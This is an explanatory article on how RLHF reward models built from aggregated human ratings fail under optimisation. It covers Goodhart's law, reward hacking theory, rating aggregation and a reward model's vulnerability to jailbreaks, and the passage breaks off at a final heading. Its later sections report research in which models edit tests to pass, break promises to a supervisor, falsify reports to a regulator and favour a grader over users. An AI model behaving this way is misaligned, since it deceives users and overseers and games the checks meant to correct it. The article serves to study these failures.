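# Goodhart failures when a model is optimised against a learned aggregate of human ratings

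## From ratings to a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though hardly anyone could write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Developers collect many such judgements, fit a single score to them, and then train a language model to produce outputs that score highly. An aggregate rating is a single score that a developer computes or learns from many raters' judgements. A reward model learns this score, so it can predict how highly people would rate an output none of them has seen.

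The true reward of an output is how well it gives developers or users what they want, and usually nobody can observe it. Training instead raises a proxy reward, which is the score the reward model gives the output. The two may agree well enough on the kinds of outputs that raters have seen. Strong optimisation moves a model away from those outputs and tends to lead it to ones where the two rewards disagree. Economists met a similar problem with money supply targets in the 1970s, and their name for it, Goodhart's law, is still used.

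### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Someone asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

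The training data will include the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the rater may have preferred it for any of these reasons. Developers hope that tens of thousands of comparisons can separate these reasons, since a single comparison cannot.

The usual pattern for turning such choices into a trained model comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The result was the reference policy. (A policy is the model being optimised, treated as a probability distribution over outputs; the reference policy is that model before it is optimised against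 the reward model.) Second, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. The team trained a reward model on these choices, starting from a language model and replacing its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Third, they optimised the policy to raise that number on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

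Training models on human ratings worked well enough to explain why the method spread. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### Fitting a score to choices

To get from choices to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

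P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models in much the same way to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14 and she feared breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A mentioned doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not expressed, and about her bridal party. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose A and three chose B. A reward model reproduces that split if it scores A about 0.29 above B, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.29)) is about 0.57, or four in seven.

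Training finds such gaps by minimising a loss. For each comparison the loss is

−log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

and the developer averages it over the whole dataset. With the gap at 0.29, every vote for A costs about 0.56 and every vote for B about 0.85. Widening the gap would make the four votes for A cheaper, but it would add more than that to the cost of the three votes for B. Narrowing it does the reverse. So the loss settles where the predicted probability matches the share of votes, at least when the reward model is flexible enough to fit each pair.

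Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. A high score therefore means that raters considered an answer better than the alternatives, not that it is necessarily good. The 0.29 also does not show what the raters disagreed about, which in this case was accuracy against coverage, or whether seven people each found the choice close or two camps each felt strongly. When raters' preferences differ, the fitted score behaves more like a Borda count, which is an option's average probability of being preferred to the others, than like any one person's opinion.

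### Raising the score

There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies both. The simpler is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no further training. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, or stronger selection for a high proxy reward.

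Researchers want to know how far this selection has moved the model, and their usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an output from the optimised policy and work out how many times likelier it is under that policy than under the reference policy. Take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over many outputs. The result is in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimised policy favours outputs that the reference policy would seldom produce. For best-of-n there is a short formula:

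KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, so a typical chosen output is about six times as likely as it was before.

The derivation of the formula assigns each output a percentile u between 0 and 1, according to where its proxy reward falls among outputs of the reference policy. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. For the best of n draws to land at u, the other n − 1 must all fall below it, so the density there is n times u to the power n − 1. That density is also the likelihood ratio between the two policies. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives the formula. The distance grows slowly with n. Stiennon and colleagues list 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512.

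Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The correction hardly matters for long texts, because a model almost never produces the same text twice in n draws. The same paper shows that a best-of-n output beats a fresh output from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. This win rate is measured with the reward function, so a high value is not evidence that people would prefer the best-of-n output.

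The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the model's weights. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the weights a little so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Run without restraint, this can carry the model a very long way, so developers usually subtract a penalty and maximise

average proxy reward − β × KL(optimised policy from reference policy)

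where β is the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The price matters a good deal. In three of their runs against the same reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 went with distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats.

The objective's exact solution, restated by Beirami and colleagues, is a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). For the wedding-dress summaries, raters split four to three, which gives a score gap of 0.29. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by more than 300. Real training runs may stop well short of this ideal, but they push in the same direction, so a near-tie among raters can become a near-certainty in the model.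 A small error in the score can grow just as much.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranged that solution to express the reward in terms of the policy and the reference policy. A developer can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method is now a standard alternative for models with openly released weights, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), but it still learns from the same kind of ratings.

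### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had until then had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen were the worst affected. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed this out in a paper at a conference in Sydney that July, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper the next year and lists it as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

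In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, rephrased it as a law about measures and targets in general. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, gave it the wording that people usually quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

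Goodhart's law is an adage, not a theorem. It doesn't specify how much optimisation a measure can withstand, how bad the results are beyond that point, or how the failure happens, though later writers have sorted the mechanisms into four variants. The mechanism in machine learning also differs from the one Goodhart had in mind. His regularities broke largely because people changed their behaviour once there was a target to meet. A reward model usually stays fixed while developers optimise against it, and the failure can occur without anyone gaming the score, because the policy moves to outputs on which the score is a worse guide. Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" for the stage at which further optimisation against the score damages the true objective.

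### Where the chain can break

Several steps separate what people want from how a model behaves. Raters give judgements, which may differ from what people want. The aggregate records part of those judgements, a reward model is trained to predict the aggregate, and the policy is optimised against those predictions. Each step can fail, and the InstructGPT paper gives examples of how.

What raters say can differ from what people want. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what a stranger meant from the text alone, without seeing where the answer would be used. They also followed OpenAI's instructions, which changed along the way. During training the team told them to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". By the team's own account, then, the training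 target was not quite the one it wanted.

The record then loses some of what raters say. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money the team had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data for those comparisons doesn't show whether the choice was obvious or would have split raters four to three.

A reward model adds its own errors when it predicts ratings. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgements they had trained on. That is respectable given how often the raters themselves disagreed. But the 69.6% is an average over fairly ordinary answers, most of them from models not yet optimised against a reward model, so it is weak evidence of how accurately a reward model judges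 the rare answer with an extreme score.

Optimisation leads the policy towards those rare answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, a policy optimised against it will produce more of that output. Researchers call this reward hacking when the policy gains proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. Reward hacking need not look like cheating. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed possibilities from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem began with their instructions to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

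## What counts as a proxy failure

Every learned score is wrong about some outputs, and often this does little harm. The harm comes when raising the score makes the outputs worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of this small enough to work through by hand.

### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt:

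| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

True quality is the chance that the response is acceptable. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, that raters happened to reward but that doesn't help the user. Response C, the worst response, scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64, which is the highest score, though only by 0.02. The reference policy produces it one time in fifty.

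As before, the ideal optimised policy weights each reference probability by exp(r/β). It is easier to follow with k = 1/β, since a larger k then means more optimisation pressure. Only differences in score matter, so take A as the baseline and set k = 30. B scores 0.14 less than A, which gives a multiplier of exp(−4.2), or 0.015. C scores 0.02 more, which gives exp(0.6), or 1.82. The three weights are then 0.49 for A, 0.49 × 0.015 = 0.007 for B and 0.02 × 1.82 = 0.036 for C. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.918, 0.014 and 0.068. Mean true quality is

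0.918 × 0.9 + 0.014 × 0.6 + 0.068 × 0.4 = 0.862

compared with 0.743 under the reference policy. At k = 200, B has all but vanished and C's multiplier is exp(4), or 54.6. C now has a weight of 1.09 against 0.49 for A, so the policy produces the worst response 69% of the time.

| k | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
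| 30 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 121 | 0.31 | 1.1 | 0.626 | 0.743 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 2.3 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| no limit | 1 | 3.9 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but true quality peaks when k is about 29 and returns to its starting value when k is about 121. Early on, optimisation mostly replaces B with A, and the score correctly ranks A above B. Once B is nearly gone, the only way left to raise the score is to replace A with C, which lowers true quality.

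Best-of-n gives the same pattern. It returns C whenever C is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Mean quality peaks at 0.84 with four draws, is lower than for a single draw from 19 draws onwards, and is 0.54 at 64 draws. Gans chose the numbers to illustrate a point, so they show that a useful score can lead to a bad result, but not how often this happens.

### Overoptimisation, reward hacking and overfitting

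In the example, true quality starts to fall at a k of about 29, which is where overoptimisation begins. A developer who stopped at k = 100 would have overoptimised, even though mean quality there, at 0.78, is still better than before training. A model can therefore be worse than it could have been without being worse than the reference policy, and a developer who compares only the first and last models will miss this.

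Reward hacking depends on how the policy gains its reward. At k = 30 the probability of C has more than tripled, so the policy is already gaining some of its reward from the spurious feature. Mean quality is nevertheless close to its peak, because the gain from switching from B to A outweighs the damage from C. Reward hacking can therefore start well before overoptimisation does, and it may not be visible in an average.

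Some researchers use these terms differently. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat overoptimisation, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. They say reward hacking occurs when optimisation systematically shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward while degrading the true reward. They also define a "proxy gap" as an output's true reward minus its proxy reward. The size of that gap is a poor test of failure because the zero point of a learned score is arbitrary.

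Overfitting is a different problem, although Gao and colleagues point out that it can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. A reward model overfits when it predicts its training comparisons better than new comparisons of the same kind, which developers can detect by holding some comparisons back. In Gans's example, the proxy correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, since nearly all such pairs are A against B. A held-out test would give about the same figure however many comparisons it had. The reward model has not overfitted, but full optimisation against it still produces the worst response every time.

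### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when there is a proxy that cannot fail in this way. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because no list earns more proxy reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

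The safe proxy is no longer safe once the robot can choose between actions at random. If it cleans only the kitchen 60% of the time and the whole house 40% of the time, its average proxy reward is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and it cleans an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 rooms. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every time, the proxy reward rises to 1, but the number of clean rooms falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.) A policy's expected reward is an average over what it might do, weighted by probability. In every other case, some small shift in those probabilities raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The result also holds when only policies that already do well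 on the proxy are available. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, where there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Because language models choose their outputs at random, every imperfect reward model is in practice hackable under the definition from Skalse and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and suggest limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. They rightly do not treat this as a forecast, and they describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts a pair of policies even if optimisation would never lead from one to the other. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, but the dishwashing reward counts as hackable simply because that behaviour exists and has a low proxy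 reward.

The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on the proxy alone, but it does not distinguish good reward models from bad ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy fails if it correlates with the true reward but fully optimising it leaves the policy worse than the reference policy. Gans's example, where the correlation starts at 0.88, also meets this definition.

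### Noise

The definition of hackability also doesn't specify how a policy comes to do worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose a summary's score is its true quality X plus an independent error Z, which might depend on who happened to rate it. Selecting summaries with high scores selects for quality, but also for lucky errors. If X and Z both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a summary with score s is

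mean of X + (s − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues use this formula to work out how noise alone could affect a reward model. The fraction at the end is the slope of the best prediction of quality from score, which is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Since the error is independent of quality, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z).

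If both means are zero and the variance is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error, the slope is two-thirds. A summary that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 4. The shortfall doubles from 1 to 2, but expected quality also doubles. This is ordinary disappointment, in which the result is worse than the score suggested but still better than before.

Noise of this kind can never make quality fall, because the slope is a ratio of variances, which is never negative and is above zero whenever quality varies. Even if the error depended on quality, the slope would be the same at every score as long as the two were jointly normal, and it would be negative only if high scores had gone with low quality from the beginning. Under joint normality, then, a score that is useful at first stays useful under any amount of optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues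 saw gold reward fall and concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another mechanism caused the fall.

People disagree about whether to call this a failure. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental variant, since no inexact measure can avoid it. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that it is just irreducible error, whereas the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat ("just use Bayes!"), which in the example means expecting 2 from a score of 3. This corrects the forecast, but it doesn't change which summary ranks first if all the scores are equally noisy. For a developer deciding how hard to optimise, the forum post seems right, because this kind of shortfall is a reason to expect less from the result but not to stop optimising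 sooner.

But a lot depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality. In Gans's example, nearly all the trouble comes from one large error on a rare response, so the errors are far from normally distributed.

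### Extremes and causes

In the extremal variant, optimisation moves outputs to a region where the earlier relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Longer answers may always have been better among those the raters saw, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and optimisation pushes length past the point where it helps. They report seeing optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better. They expect this variant to account for most of the fall in gold reward in their experiments, though they didn't test the variants separately.

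Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two kinds, which need different fixes. In the first, the learned relationship is too simple. A reward model that has seen only answers of 50 to 300 words may fit a straight line to a curve, and ratings of longer answers would correct it. In the second, the relationship itself changes. Their example is an instrument that gives low readings once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The same could happen if raters read short answers carefully and skimmed long ones. More ratings of long answers would then make the reward model better at predicting the scores that raters give when they skim.

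The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer because more information takes more words to convey. Length then predicts quality without causing it. A policy that learns to pad its answers will gain length and proxy reward but no information. This doesn't require an extreme output and can happen when the policy stretches 100 words of content to 200.

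Gao and colleagues use padding to illustrate causal failure, but Manheim and Garrabrant define it more narrowly. Their definition covers interventions, such as a teacher altering students' grades, but not selection among existing cases. Under that definition, best-of-n and reinforcement learning can fail differently on the same reward model. Best-of-n chooses among answers the reference policy has written, and the longer ones may still be more informative on average. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so it can make answers longer without making them more informative.

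### When the model has beliefs about its grader

In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of British authorities in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. The equivalent for ratings is a restaurant owner who knows what the score is used for and raises it directly by giving a free dessert to anyone who posts a five-star review.

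In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might break down for models that were. More recent research studies reward-seeking, in which a model represents whatever is grading it and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking and stresses that neither implies the other. For example, a model might learn to skip difficult software tests as a narrow habit, with no notion of a grader, while a reward-seeking model might behave impeccably if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

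This makes reward-seeking hard to measure, since a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper by the same team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that treated claims about the grader as true, because a capable model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or suspect a test.

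One copy of a model learned from documents that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact Python syntax for building lists, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because in earlier trials, when the documents gave only one party's preference, models tended to infer that other parties shared it. The documents also described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

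The team applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these against each other, the results changed much less between checkpoints.

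A further test put honesty at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

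The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. The 9% rate is more revealing because the checkpoint mostly kept its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership in the same documents preferred a finished task. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

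Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On the comprehension measure, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than how to edit them.

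All of this is weaker evidence about reward models trained on human ratings. The documents described an automated code grader, the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the team did not check.

Even so, the experiment shows a route to failure that does not depend on search. In Gans's example, the model has to sample response C before best-of-n can select it or reinforcement learning can reward it. The o3 checkpoints, however, changed their behaviour after reading about what a grader rewards, without being rewarded for the change. A model like this could produce a response that its reward model overrates at its first opportunity. Its good behaviour in a test may also reveal little about what it would do if it believed the grader rewarded something else.

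## What is lost when ratings are combined into one score

In Gans's example, the score misled because raters rewarded a confident tone that did not help the user. A score can also mislead when people want different things, because it gives each answer only one number. This can happen even if every rater knows what they want and reports it honestly, the developer has unlimited comparisons, and the reward model fits those comparisons as well as any score could.

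### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The most obvious example is the rater's identity, since developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. The rater's instructions and passing lapses of attention can also be hidden context.

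Their main example is a company's chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company trains the chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The feedback includes whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students.

Siththaranjan and colleagues don't say how much each group gains or loses, but suppose that 80% of customers are high-income and lose 1 point of utility by reading a paragraph that is no use to them. The other 20% gain 20 points, because the grant is how they can afford college. Mentioning the grant is then worth

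0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points

to the average user. But four customers in five prefer the answer without it, so Bradley–Terry fitting gives silence a score that is log 4, or about 1.39, higher.

Optimising this score lowers average utility from the start, because there are only two kinds of answer and the score ranks the worse one higher. In Gans's example, by contrast, true quality rose before it fell. If the reference policy mentions the grant half the time, average utility starts at 1.6. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of leaving the grant out by 4^10, about a million, and average utility falls almost to zero.

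More comparisons from the same customers would make the 80% figure more precise, but they would not show whether the minority gains 20 points or 3. The votes would be the same in both cases. If the gain is only 3 points, mentioning the grant leaves the average user 0.2 points worse off, so it is better not to mention it.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

With two options, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score. With more options, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks them by Borda count, which is each option's average win rate against the others. The result assumes that the developer draws pairs at random and that the reward model can give each option any score.

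*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that when the loss is minimised, answers with higher Borda counts always get higher scores. An answer's Borda count is its actual win rate averaged over its opponents. At the minimum, a small change to any one answer's score cannot reduce the loss further, which requires each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, to equal its Borda count. Because the predicted average rises with the answer's score, a higher Borda count requires a higher score. The survey traces the equality between predicted and actual averages to Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did so independently.

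The fit therefore matches each answer's average win rate, but it may not match the win rate for any particular pair. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what can go wrong:

| Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

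A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to B and to C. But 90% prefer B to C, which gives B a higher Borda count than A. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.15 above A, and so predict that 46% of raters would choose A over B, when 60% do. These scores rank B first even though, in every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring options that many people find acceptable over options that fewer people strongly support. Critics have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which changes the rule to one that ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Option A would come first under that rule. But majority voting needs several raters per pair, and InstructGPT's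 developers mostly paid for one.

The ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose the developer adds two paraphrases of B, and raters are evenly split between the three versions. A's Borda count stays at 0.60, since it still beats every other answer 60% of the time. Each version of B now has a count of (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.575, so A takes the lead even though no rater has changed their mind. Language models often produce such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

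### When the score matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the score ranks answers the same way as average utility if people's deviations from each answer's average utility are independent between answers and have the same distribution for every answer. That distribution must also be reasonably well behaved, as normal and uniform distributions are. Errors from careless rating meet these conditions if they are about equally severe for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet them, because everyone's deviation is zero for an answer that leaves out the grant, while for one that mentions it the deviation is −4.2 for most people and +16.8 for the rest.

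No algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to every rater, while half the raters value a second answer at 3 and the other half value it at −1. The second answer is better on average by 1 point. If the two halves instead value it at 1 and −3, it is worse on average by 1 point. Raters split evenly in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only comparisons must give both populations the same ranking and be wrong about at least one of them.

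Collecting a little more information from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the different types of rater in the population, but one is not. How long a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

All of this assumes that the goal is to maximise average utility. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF, is a classic argument for that goal. It shows that society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities if three conditions hold: individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

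But an average gives people with intense preferences a lot of power. The Borda count effectively replaces each person's utility for an answer with its rank among the available answers, so in the table it would make no difference if the 60% valued A at 1,000 instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring intensity hurts the low-income students, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If 1% of users valued abusive answers at 1,000 points and everyone else lost 5 points from them, average utility would favour abusive answers. Even without extreme preferences, one can reasonably care about how utility is spread. If one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest, the averages are equal, but Halpern and colleagues note that a more egalitarian objective would choose the first.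 So the Borda count is sometimes the safer rule, though hardly any developer will have chosen it for that reason.

### An experiment with mixed labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case of hidden context that arises in practice, where raters follow different instructions. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers and others chose the less harmful one. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so the prompts largely revealed which instructions applied. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human rater, the two agreed 63% of the time.

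They then fine-tuned reward models from Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe answer and one harmful one, and they counted how often the harmful answer scored higher.

One alternative tested alongside standard reward models is distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a spread of possible utilities instead of one number. The categorical version assigns probabilities to ten utility levels, and training adjusts these probabilities so that comparing random draws for two answers reproduces the raters' choices. A developer can then rank answers cautiously, by the utility that each has a 99% chance of exceeding, according to the model.

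| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The model trained only on harmlessness does no better than chance on this measure, so its low jailbreak rate is not very impressive.

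Distributional preference learning (DPL) estimates a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score, so responses can be ranked by the low end of that distribution. One jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A DPL model gave the article a higher average utility than a refusal, but also a wider spread, because it was helpful but harmful. Ranking by the low end put the refusal first. Compared with a standard model trained on the combined ratings, this method nearly halved the jailbreak failures but lowered accuracy by two points. When responses were ranked by average utility instead, DPL did worse than the standard model.

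DPL also detected the mixture without any information about it. In another version of DPL, the answer accounted for 89% of the variation in utility with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both.

The experiment demonstrates reasonably well that mixing objectives can make a reward model favour jailbroken answers, but it is weaker evidence for the remedy. The team created the mixture by relabelling and scored only fixed pairs of answers, so the results don't show whether the cautious score would remain reliable when a policy is optimised against it. The same uncertainty applies to other cautious objectives.

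### How large the loss can be

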